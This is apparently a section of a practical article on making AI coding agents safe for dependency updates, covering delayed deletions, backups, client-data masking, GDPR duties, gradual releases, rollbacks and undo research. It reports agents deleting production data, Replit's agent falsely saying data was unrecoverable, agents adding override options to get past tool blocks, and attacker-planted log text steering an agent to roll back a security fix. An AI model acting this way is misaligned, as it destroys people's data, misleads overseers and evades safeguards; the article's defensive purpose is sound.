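Abdelwahab describes a program that marks a volume for deletion, calculates when to delete it, and waits. The owner receives an email with a link to cancel. In the support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon had kept repeating the command and reported that deletions weren't working because the volumes still appeared in the list, when in fact the deletions were pending. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so the response to the first request should say that the deletion is pending.

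Delaying a deletion helps only if somebody notices it in time to stop it. The agent's credential must not allow it to cancel the delay or approve the deletion. The person who approves the deletion should see the name of the environment, the size of the data and the date of the last backup, since few people would recognize a volume by its identification number.

Railway's delay applies only to whole volumes, so it wouldn't have helped in the July 2026 case, where Prisma deleted a database's contents but left the storage in place. Preventing that requires limits on database commands. Prisma 8, the version that Madden describes, no longer uses a shadow database or has a command to reset one. It also labels each step of a migration, so a pipeline could apply a step that adds a column but hold a step that destroys data for a person to review.

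Madden argues that deletions like these are failures of the tools more than of the agents. He works for a company that sells a safer tool, but his example is a good one. When an older tool blocked a risky command, its error message often named the option that would override the block, and an agent trying to finish its task may add that option. Prisma 8 still has an option to accept destructive changes, though it covers only the changes in the current plan. As Madden accepts, no tool can stop a program that has the database password from connecting in some other way.

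He also describes an upcoming service that would run migrations remotely, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs permission to change the production database. It would make each migration a staged write, testing it on a copy of the database and making a backup before the real change. The copy would contain real client records, so it would need the same protection as the original.

Backups should belong to a different account from the data they protect. According to Railway's documentation, as quoted by Crane, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure. Those copies probably saved PocketOS's data. But for more than 30 hours Crane couldn't find out whether any data could be recovered, so PocketOS couldn't plan on having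 them.

With a separate backup account, the production system can send new copies but can't delete old ones. A lock can protect each copy for a fixed period, even from an administrator. That period needs a limit because backups contain client data, which contracts or privacy law may require the company to delete eventually. The company also has to practise restoring the copies, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

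### How client data gets into an update

An agent can expose client data without connecting to production. Suppose the rental-software company updates a library that reads spreadsheets. One test fails and prints the row that caused the problem. Years ago, a developer made the test file from a real client's bookings, so the row contains a driver's name, telephone number and licence number. The agent reads the error and sends it to the model provider in its next request.

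Nobody in this example decided to share personal data with an AI company. A firewall wouldn't have stopped it either, because the agent has to be able to reach its model. Client data can enter an update task from several places:

- **Test fixtures**, which are sample files and records that tests use. Developers often copy them from real cases because those cases once caused a bug.
- **Logs** from a failed build or a running service, which may include names, email addresses or access tokens.
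- **Error reports**, which can contain the whole request that a customer sent. People also paste these into issues, where an agent may read them for background.
- **Database copies**, such as a staging system that somebody filled from production to make it realistic.
- **Private client code**, if the company maintains software that belongs to its clients. The code may contain no personal data at all and still be confidential.

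An agent may also spread the data further by quoting a log in its pull request or saving a failing record as a new test file. Anyone can then read the data if the repository is public, and even in a private repository it stays in the project's history after someone deletes it.

A team can reduce the agent's exposure to client data before the agent starts. It can search test fixtures for real names and account numbers, keep production logs out of the agent's container, and have the test program print a record's number instead of its contents. Staging should never contain an unmasked copy of production data.

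### Masking and synthetic data

Masking replaces identifying values in real records. A masked booking might turn "Anna Kowalska" into "Customer 4821" and move her date of birth by a few weeks. Each customer needs the same number in the bookings and payments tables, because tests that connect the two will break if the numbers differ.

Masking a value by replacing it with its hash, a common method, is easy to reverse when there are few possible values. A nine-digit telephone number has at most a billion, so a computer that tries 100 million a second can hash them all in ten seconds and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the agent cannot access the key.

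Free text is harder to mask, and even a good filter can miss some names in a large collection. Suppose 500 of a database's 50,000 booking notes each mention one person by name. A program that finds 95% of those mentions leaves 25 names unmasked. A record without a name can also identify someone. If only one person rented a van in a small town on a particular day, the rental company's staff will probably know who it was.

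Synthetic data avoids most of this because a program makes up the records from rules. It suits routine tests well, and a team can safely give it to an agent. But it contains only the oddities that somebody thought to include. Real bookings may have surnames of 70 characters, apostrophes in unexpected places, or a return date before the pick-up date. An update could fail on any of these after passing every test on synthetic data.

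The team can turn each real failure into an invented example. If a customer's long surname crashes the new version, a developer writes a test with a made-up surname of the same length. A model trained on real records can also generate synthetic ones, but it may reproduce some of the originals, so the team needs to check the output before treating it as anonymous.

Neither method works well for private client code, because an agent can't repair code it isn't allowed to read. If a client won't allow its code to be sent to a model provider, the company has to run a model on its own machines or leave the work to people.

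### Where the data goes

A prompt may pass through several companies. At PocketOS, the editor came from Cursor, the model from Anthropic and the hosting from Railway. Each of these companies may use others, such as cloud providers or support services. The agent's program may also save the conversation on the developer's machine, and the CI service keeps its own logs.

The company needs to know how long each recipient keeps the data, whether the recipient may train models on it, which subcontractors can see it, and in which countries. A small change in settings can alter the answers. For example, a team that assigns one dependency alert to several agents may send the same code to more than one model company. Buying a model through a cloud provider can also change who processes the prompts and where. A promise to store data in the European Union doesn't necessarily mean that the model runs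 there.

### What the law and contracts require

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the rental example, the rental business is normally the controller and the software company its processor. If an agent sends customers' details to a model provider, that provider usually becomes another processor further down the chain, often called a subprocessor.

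Article 28 sets the terms for such a chain. A controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, under a contract that requires them to:

- follow the controller's documented instructions, including on transfers outside the EU
- keep the data confidential and secure
- help the controller answer people's requests and meet its own security duties
- delete or return the data at the end of the service
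- provide evidence of compliance and allow audits

The processor also needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. The authorisation can be general, but the processor must then tell the controller about any planned change so that the controller can object. It must impose the same data-protection duties on the new processor, and it remains fully liable to the controller if that processor fails to meet them. A software company may therefore have to tell its clients before it switches on a new coding agent that will receive their personal data.

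Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It mentions encryption, pseudonymisation (masking that can be reversed with separately stored information), the ability to restore data promptly after an incident, and regular testing of the security measures. It doesn't prescribe separate cloud accounts or a 48-hour delay, but a company that gave an agent unlimited production access would probably struggle to call its security appropriate.

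Under the GDPR, accidental loss or destruction of personal data counts as a breach even if nobody has stolen it. A processor in PocketOS's position would have to inform its clients without undue delay. The clients would then normally have 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. The law generally still applies to masked data for anyone who can link it back to a person.

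Client contracts often go further. They may name the permitted subprocessors and countries, require notice of a breach within a day or two, or forbid using client material to train models. Some now require written consent before any AI tool handles the client's code. These terms matter especially for private code, because the GDPR protects personal data and barely covers trade secrets. The strictest client's terms may have to govern a shared repository, since an agent can't easily keep the clients' material separate there.

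The business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic rule out training on customers' prompts and outputs by default. GitHub makes a similar commitment for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise. All three offer data-processing agreements and publish lists of their subprocessors, which a company can compare with what it has promised its clients.

How long providers keep data varies more. Under their standard terms, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept most API prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and sometimes longer, for example when a safety system flags a possible violation. Both offer to keep nothing for approved customers, although some features are excluded. GitHub's retention periods depend on which part of Copilot a team uses. These terms change fairly often, so a company should keep a dated copy of the ones it relied on.

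A court can also override a provider's data-deletion terms. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including those of API customers without a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI had to keep new data under the order until September of that year.

OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub may train on material from their individual plans, depending on the user's settings. If a developer runs a coding agent on client code through a personal account, the company's agreement with the provider doesn't cover that use. A company can prevent most of this by running agents only in an environment it controls, with its own business key in the proxy and no way to sign in to a personal account.

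## Detecting a bad update and rolling it back

Tests, reviewers and waiting periods all miss some bad updates, so a team also needs to notice faults in production and undo them. In 2026, an automated dependency upgrade at Spotify failed after passing its checks. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Tyson Singer, the company's head of technology and platforms, doesn't say whether a script or an agent made the change, how long the fault lasted, or how Spotify undid it.

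According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), AI-assisted development has more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merges each month. Faults are likely to become more frequent too, and their number would also more than double if the share of faulty changes stayed the same. Spotify is responding by strengthening safeguards, adding capacity for rollbacks, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the component. The scheduling is probably the easiest of these to copy. It doesn't prevent faults, but somebody who knows the component will be at work when one appears.

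### Releasing to a small share of users first

A gradual release sends a small share of traffic to the new version while the old version serves everyone else. If the new version does well for a set time, its share rises, for example from 1% to 10%, 50% and then 100%. If its errors exceed a stated threshold, the platform automatically sends all traffic back to the old version. The first users can also be volunteers. Nightly builds of Spotify's mobile app go to employees and a group of outside testers, according to ByteByteGo's *How Spotify Ships to 675 Million Users Every Week Without Breaking Things*.

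Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second and 0.1% of them normally fail. A bad update raises the failure rate to 1.1%. The team watches for ten minutes before deciding to roll back, and the rollback takes another five.

| | 1% of traffic | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in ten minutes | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| Errors expected from the old version | 6 | 600 |
| Errors from the bad version | 66 | 6,600 |
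| Extra failed requests after 15 minutes | 90 | 9,000 |

A count of 66 errors is far above the usual 6, so the small share is enough to expose this fault, with a hundredth of the harm.

The threshold could be more than 20 errors in any ten-minute period. If errors were independent, a good version would cross it by chance about once in 700,000 periods. Real errors tend to come in clusters, so false alarms would be more common. The bad version produces 6.6 errors a minute and would cross the threshold after a little over three minutes. If the platform acts at that point, only about 50 extra requests fail.

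It is better to compare the new version with the old one over the same minutes than with yesterday's figures. If a supplier's outage causes errors in both versions, the comparison will show that the update isn't the cause and that rolling back won't help.

This method misses smaller faults. If the error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, the 6,000 requests produce 6.6 errors on average, 0.6 more than usual. Chance alone often moves the count by two or three, so the team would not notice the increase. To tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence, they would need about 900,000 requests. The old version would produce about 900 errors in that many requests, give or take 30, and the fault would add 90. Collecting that many requests takes 25 hours at 1% of traffic.

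Once everyone has the new version, this small fault causes 8,640 failed requests a day, almost as many as the large fault causes in 15 minutes of full release. Singer describes a similar problem with Spotify's mobile app, where each release can look healthy while small regressions accumulate. A team should therefore keep watching after the release is complete and compare error rates over weeks as well as minutes.

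Small services have the same difficulty with large faults. If a service receives 10 requests a second and sends 1% of its traffic to the bad version, that version receives only 60 requests in ten minutes and fails fewer than one of them on average. The service would have to send it all the traffic to see 66 errors in that time. It would do better to release to a larger share of traffic for longer and rely more on tests.

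Counting errors also misses faults that don't produce any. In June 2026, a bad deployment made several tools unavailable to Copilot's cloud agent. GitHub (2026) reports that about 8% of the affected tool calls failed, but many of the failures were silent and the agent's jobs appeared to succeed. The fault lasted more than 45 hours before GitHub reverted the deployment. A team should also count the results that users want, such as completed bookings or opened pull requests, and set a threshold for drops in those counts.

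### A dependency that updated itself

A gradual release works only if the team controls when a new version arrives. On 4 June 2026, Copilot's code review service began to fail after the release of a new dependency version that was incompatible with the service's runtime environment. GitHub (2026) explains in its June availability report that the service's workflow automatically used the latest release without enough compatibility checks.

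Over 85 minutes, an average of 81.6% of review requests failed, about 36,800 in all. GitHub removed the bad version and redeployed the service. The company is now pinning the dependency and adding compatibility checks for future releases.

The figures imply about 530 requests a minute. If GitHub had sent 1% of them to the new version, it would have received about 53 requests in ten minutes and about 43 would have failed, which any sensible threshold would catch. But many of the failing jobs kept running until they timed out, so an alarm that counted failures only after jobs ended might have reacted late. An alarm for a fall in completed reviews would probably have been faster. GitHub has promised shorter time limits and better monitoring of reviews that don't complete.

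### Four ways to undo an update

People often use "roll back" for four different actions:

| Action | When it is fastest | What it leaves changed |
|---|---|---|
| Revert the commit | The team has merged the update but not deployed it | The running system, until the next deployment |
| Redeploy the previous build | The fault is in production, and the old build can still use the data | The repository, which still contains the update, and any data the new version wrote |
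| Switch off a feature | Only code behind a switch is failing | The new dependency version, which keeps running |
| Fix forward with a further change | The team knows the cause and the repair is small, or the old build can't use the new data | The new version and its data, plus whatever the repair changes |

For a fault in production, redeploying the previous build is usually the best first step because it needs no new code or diagnosis. The team should then pause deployments and revert the commit. Otherwise, the next routine merge will redeploy the bad update, which is still in the main branch.

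A revert has to undo the whole update. In js-wacz, reverting only Dependabot's commit would restore glob 8 but leave the code repaired for the newer version, and that code would then fail at the import line.

At Buffer, which makes software for scheduling social media posts, reverting a bad dependency change didn't immediately fix the app it had broken. The change was meant for one backend service, but it rewrote the lockfile that all the company's projects shared. This changed the versions other projects received, and Buffer's publishing app stopped loading. Buffer reports that engineers found and reverted the change, but the revert touched only the lockfile, which didn't trigger a new build of the app. The first deployment therefore did nothing, and Buffer had to deploy again. The app was down for about 25 minutes, but no content was lost.

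If Buffer had kept the app's previous build ready to deploy, it could have restored that build without waiting for a new one. Teams can also avoid the false start by checking which build is running after a deployment, since a deployment can succeed without changing anything. Another lesson from Buffer is that when a small update changes thousands of lines of a lockfile, reviewers should check what else it affects.

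Switching off a feature can take seconds, but it seldom helps with a dependency update, because a program normally loads one version of a package and uses it everywhere. A team can prepare for a risky migration by installing both versions under different names, which npm allows, and using a switch to select one. The team then has to maintain two sets of calls until it removes the old version, so this is worth doing only for a few important packages.

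Rolling back a bad update first gives the team time to write and test the repair properly. An agent may instead tend to fix forward, by writing another change, because that is what it does best. Fixing forward is reasonable when the cause is obvious. On 10 June, about 9% of requests to GitHub's API failed because a service had picked up the wrong host setting, and GitHub deployed the correct one. But a hurried repair can cause a second fault. In May, work to repair an incident in GitHub Actions introduced the configuration problem that caused another incident the next day, according to GitHub (2026).

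### Why the old build must be kept

Rebuilding last week's code may not reproduce last week's build. Without a lockfile, the rebuild may fetch the release that caused the fault. Even with one, the operating system image or the build tools may have changed, or the registry may have removed a package. A rebuild also takes time and depends on the registry and CI working during an incident.

The team should keep the exact files that ran before so that it can restore them in a rollback. It should store each build under its hash, with a record of its configuration, and protect the most recent working builds from automatic clean-up. If a service deploys ten times a day, the store keeps only the last five builds, and a fault goes unnoticed for a day, every build from before the fault will have been deleted. The team should therefore keep builds by age as well as by number.

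The old build may also depend on a setting that the team has since deleted or a password that has expired. On 17 June, a configuration change removed most of Copilot's frontier chat models for 54 minutes, and GitHub recovered by reverting the change. Redeploying old code with the new configuration might not have helped. A kept build also contains old dependencies, so a team shouldn't return to one from months ago without checking it for known vulnerabilities.

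### Who may trigger a rollback

When a release in progress crosses its threshold, a fixed rule should return traffic to a build that was working minutes earlier. The rule reacts quickly and always does the same thing.

*Deploy Safety*, from the workplace messaging company Slack, reports that 73% of Slack's customer-facing incidents came from its own changes, especially code deployments, and that customers found interruptions more disruptive after about 10 minutes. Slack therefore aimed to detect and undo faults within 10 minutes automatically or 20 minutes by hand, before a bad deployment had reached 10% of its servers.

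Slack first gave engineers automatic alerts and let them trigger the rollback, then introduced automatic rollbacks in April 2024. By January 2025, the hours of customer impact from serious incidents caused by changes had fallen 90% from the worst quarter. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, and Slack was running several other projects at the same time. However, the large improvement came after Slack automated rollbacks, and Slack attributes some of it to that step.

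A person should decide whether to roll back an update when the rollback could itself do harm. This includes updates that changed a database or fixed a vulnerability, and versions that have been live long enough for other systems to depend on them. The person on call should be able to start an ordinary rollback without asking a manager, since an unnecessary one normally does little harm.

An agent is most useful for finding the cause. It can match the start of the errors to recent deployments, read the logs, and prepare a revert for a person to approve. But logs can contain text from outsiders, so an attacker who wants a security fix removed could send requests that produce alarming log entries. An agent that reads them might conclude that the fix is faulty.

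The agent should therefore only request a rollback, as a staged write. A separate job can carry out the request automatically if the target is the last working build, the database hasn't changed since that build, and the update being rolled back didn't fix a known vulnerability. Otherwise, the job should call a person. This lets an agent help overnight with a fault that the fixed rule missed.

### What a rollback can't restore

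Returning to an old build changes which code runs from then on. Much of what the bad version has already done remains:

- **Database structures.** If the update renamed a column, the old build will look for the previous name and fail. Restoring a backup brings the name back but loses everything customers have entered since the backup.
- **Sent messages.** A team can't recall an email with the wrong price, so it has to send a correction. Messages may also be waiting in a queue, which the team should pause before it does anything else.
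- **Leaked secrets.** If the update was malicious, the attacker keeps any password or token it copied. The team has to cancel every secret that the package could read, including those on build machines and developers' laptops.
- **Published packages.** Other people's copies stay where they are even if the registry withdraws the release, so the maintainers also have to publish a repaired version.

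Bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are also harder to undo, a manager at Rubrik told IT Brew for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* Rubrik sells a "rewind" tool for agents' changes to files and databases.

Failed work may also need repeating. After the June incident, GitHub's *Copilot Code Review Failing* (2026) told customers they might need to request their reviews again. A service that records failed requests can repeat them itself, as long as repeating one doesn't charge a customer twice.

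Recovering lost data requires backups that the faulty program can't reach, as PocketOS learned. People should also check any claim by an agent that data can't be recovered. After Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's database in 2025, it reported that the data couldn't be restored. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that this was a hallucination and that the company had reversed the deletion using saved checkpoints.

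### Changing a database in stages

A team can usually avoid the database problem by making only changes that the previous build can work with. A gradual release requires this anyway, because the old and new versions use the same database at the same time.

Suppose the rental-software company updates its database library, and the new version handles dates differently. Bookings currently store the pick-up time as text, such as "3 May, 14:00", in a column called `pickup`. The new version needs a proper date with a time zone, in a column called `pickup_at`. Converting the column in one step would break the old build at once. The company can do it in six steps instead:

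| Step | Change | Which earlier build still works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add `pickup_at`, empty and optional | Build A, the original, which ignores the new column |
| 2 | Deploy build B, which writes both columns and reads `pickup` | Build A |
| 3 | Fill in `pickup_at` for existing bookings and check the results | Build A, though any bookings it changes will need filling in again |
| 4 | Deploy build C, which writes both columns and reads `pickup_at` | Build B |
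| 5 | Deploy build D, which uses only `pickup_at` | Build C |
| 6 | Delete `pickup` | None of A, B or C |

`pickup_at` has to be optional in step 1 because build A will keep adding bookings without it. Step 3 should update the table in small batches, since one huge update can block other users. After step 4, the company can return to build B without losing a booking, because build C has kept the old column up to date.

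From step 5 onwards, new bookings leave the old column empty. Build C would still work, because it reads `pickup_at`, but build B would show those bookings with no pick-up time. The company should wait at each step for as long as it might need to go back, perhaps a week before step 5 and a month before step 6. It should also back up the old column before deleting it.

An agent could write builds B, C and D and the script for step 3, and a fixed job could apply the database changes. This method takes several deployments for what looks like a single change, and it requires removing the temporary code afterwards. For a column that customers depend on, that extra work is much better than losing a day's bookings. If the new library can't handle the text format, the team should keep the old one for builds that read `pickup`.

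### When the update was a security fix

Rolling back a security update reopens the vulnerability, often when attackers can already read about it in an advisory. The team has to compare the harm from the fault with the risk from the vulnerability. The earlier example of waiting periods assumed a 0.0005 chance of an attack each day and a cost of 500,000 per attack, so an open vulnerability costs 250 a day on average. If the faulty update costs 2,000 a day, rolling it back for three days while the team repairs it saves 6,000 and adds an expected loss of 750. If attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability widely, keeping the faulty update could easily be the better choice.

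When rolling back an update would restore a vulnerability, the maintainers may have fixed it in a smaller release on the old line, which avoids the breaking change. The team could also switch off the vulnerable feature or block outside access to it until the repair is ready. If the team does roll back to the vulnerable version, it should set a deadline for installing the fix and name the person responsible, because the missing fix is easy to forget once the service works again.

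The update bot may also undo the rollback. After a revert, the manifest lists the old version again, so the bot detects an outdated package and may propose the same update at its next run. The tests passed the first time and will probably pass again, so auto-merge could put the fault back into production overnight. A waiting period won't prevent this, since the release has already reached the minimum age.

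When the team reverts a bad update, it should also block that version. Dependabot and Renovate both allow rules for this. The rule should name only the bad version, so that the bot can still propose the repaired one. A coding agent that can edit the manifest needs the same restriction, enforced by the program that checks its version choices. The team should also add a test that fails with the bad version. If the next release has the same fault, the test will catch it even after somebody removes the block.

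### Undo for agents

Researchers have proposed several ways for agents to undo their own actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, in which a separate "undo agent" records executed actions and can reverse them. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a person can inspect them before approving the action. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt.

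Restoring both the files and the agent's conversation is important because undoing what an agent believes is different from undoing what it has changed in the world (*Revisable by Design*, 2026). If only the files are restored, the agent may treat the repair as already made, while restoring the conversation may lead it to repeat an action that has already happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several 2026 studies found restoring a checkpoint can repeat actions outside the system unless the software has recorded which ones it carried out. Some systems instead take an offsetting action, such as a refund, but that can fail too.

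In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. They tested some common undo methods on small made-up files and databases. When someone had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's work in all eight cases. In a SQLite database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added later.

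In Git, when a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A revert that names the agent's commit avoids this particular mistake. Waghmare and Sufi also tried a guard that stops the undo if anything has changed since the agent acted. It preserved the later work every time but left the undo for a person to finish. The tests are too few to show how often these problems occur, but a team can easily repeat them before trusting an undo command.

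An agent also may not know whether its action succeeded. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as renewing subscriptions and changing databases, then repeated the tasks with a fault in which the service carried out the request but its confirmation never arrived. Without the fault, the agents completed 83.54% of the tasks. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.72% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply trying again produced a duplicate effect in 53.33% of trials.

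The main experiment used two small Llama models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform, although the gap also appeared with larger commercial models. The remedy, which depends less on the model, is for the agent to attach a unique key to its request so that the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. In the test, the three services that supported such keys had no duplicates and a recovery rate of 100%.

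If an agent rolling back an update asks to "go back one version" and doesn't receive an answer, asking again could take the service back two versions. Naming the build avoids this, because a request to "run build 41" has the same result however often the agent sends it.

The broadest test, *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), collected 129 errors that agents had made in tasks such as customer service and managing personal apps, to see whether agents could repair them. It restored the situation just after each error and had other models continue. The best model recovered completely in 16% of cases without help, and in 27% when given a description of the error and guidance on repairing it.

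To recover completely, the model had to correct the error, leave other data intact, finish the original task and, where there was a user, tell them about the error. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the errors couldn't be corrected and didn't know whether another 57 could. On 18 customer-service errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol with guidance recovered completely from 13, while Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 but never recovered completely. A strong model with a tested plan can therefore do fairly well, which is a good reason to write the rollback plan before the release.

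In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error, sometimes a duplicate payment, in place. Dokme and colleagues also found that some agents corrected an error and later undid the correction. Because completing a task doesn't prove that the error was repaired, an ordinary program should check for the specific damage, such as missing rows or duplicate charges, after an agent handles an incident.

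None of these experiments involved an agent rolling back a dependency update in a live service. For now, it is safer to let a script perform the rollback and have the agent help decide whether one is needed. A PwC consultant quoted by IT Brew suggests that scripts for critical changes should also write an "undo file", which records either the original state or the exact steps to restore it.

### A rollback drill

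A team learns whether its rollback works by using it. Slack found that engineers hesitated to use unfamiliar tools during an incident because they feared making things worse, even when they knew a rollback was the recommended step. The company trained engineers directly, sometimes more than once, and concluded that they need to use the tools often, not only in emergencies.

The rental-software company could run this drill on a working day, in staging or with a small share of production traffic that contains only test customers:

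1. A program creates one test booking a minute, so that the team can count what goes missing.
2. Someone deploys a build with a deliberate fault, such as an error for every tenth test customer.
3. The usual alarms have to detect it. The person on call knows that a drill will happen that week but not when.
4. The person on call follows the written instructions to return to the previous build, without help from whoever wrote them.
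5. The team checks the hash of the running build and confirms that test bookings work again.
6. Someone reverts the commit, blocks the version, and runs the update bot to see whether it proposes the update again.
7. The team restores the latest backup into an empty account and counts the test bookings.

The company should write down three results:

| Measure | How to count it | Example |
|---|---|---|
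| Time to detect | From the first request the faulty build handles to the first alarm | 10:30 to 10:34, or 4 minutes |
| Time to restore | From the same first request until the error rate is back to normal | 10:30 to 10:43, or 13 minutes |
| Data lost | Test bookings made before the fault that are missing from the restored backup | 450, if the backup dates from 03:00 |

Detection took 4 minutes and recovery took 9, both measured from the first faulty request, so a better alarm could save at most 4 minutes. Restoring the backup would lose 450 bookings, or seven and a half hours of customers' work. A company that can't accept that loss needs more frequent backups, however quickly it can redeploy a build.

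The team should also record every problem that made a step fail or forced someone to improvise, such as a deleted build, an expired password or an instruction that only its author understood. Returning to an old build is quick enough to practise every month. Restoring a backup takes longer, so a small company may only need to practise it once a quarter.

Companies often set targets for these results in advance. A recovery-time objective limits how long a service may be down, and a recovery-point objective limits how much recent data it may lose. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, found that none of the work it covered measured either objective. A team therefore has no published figures for agents and has to judge its results against its own targets and previous drills.
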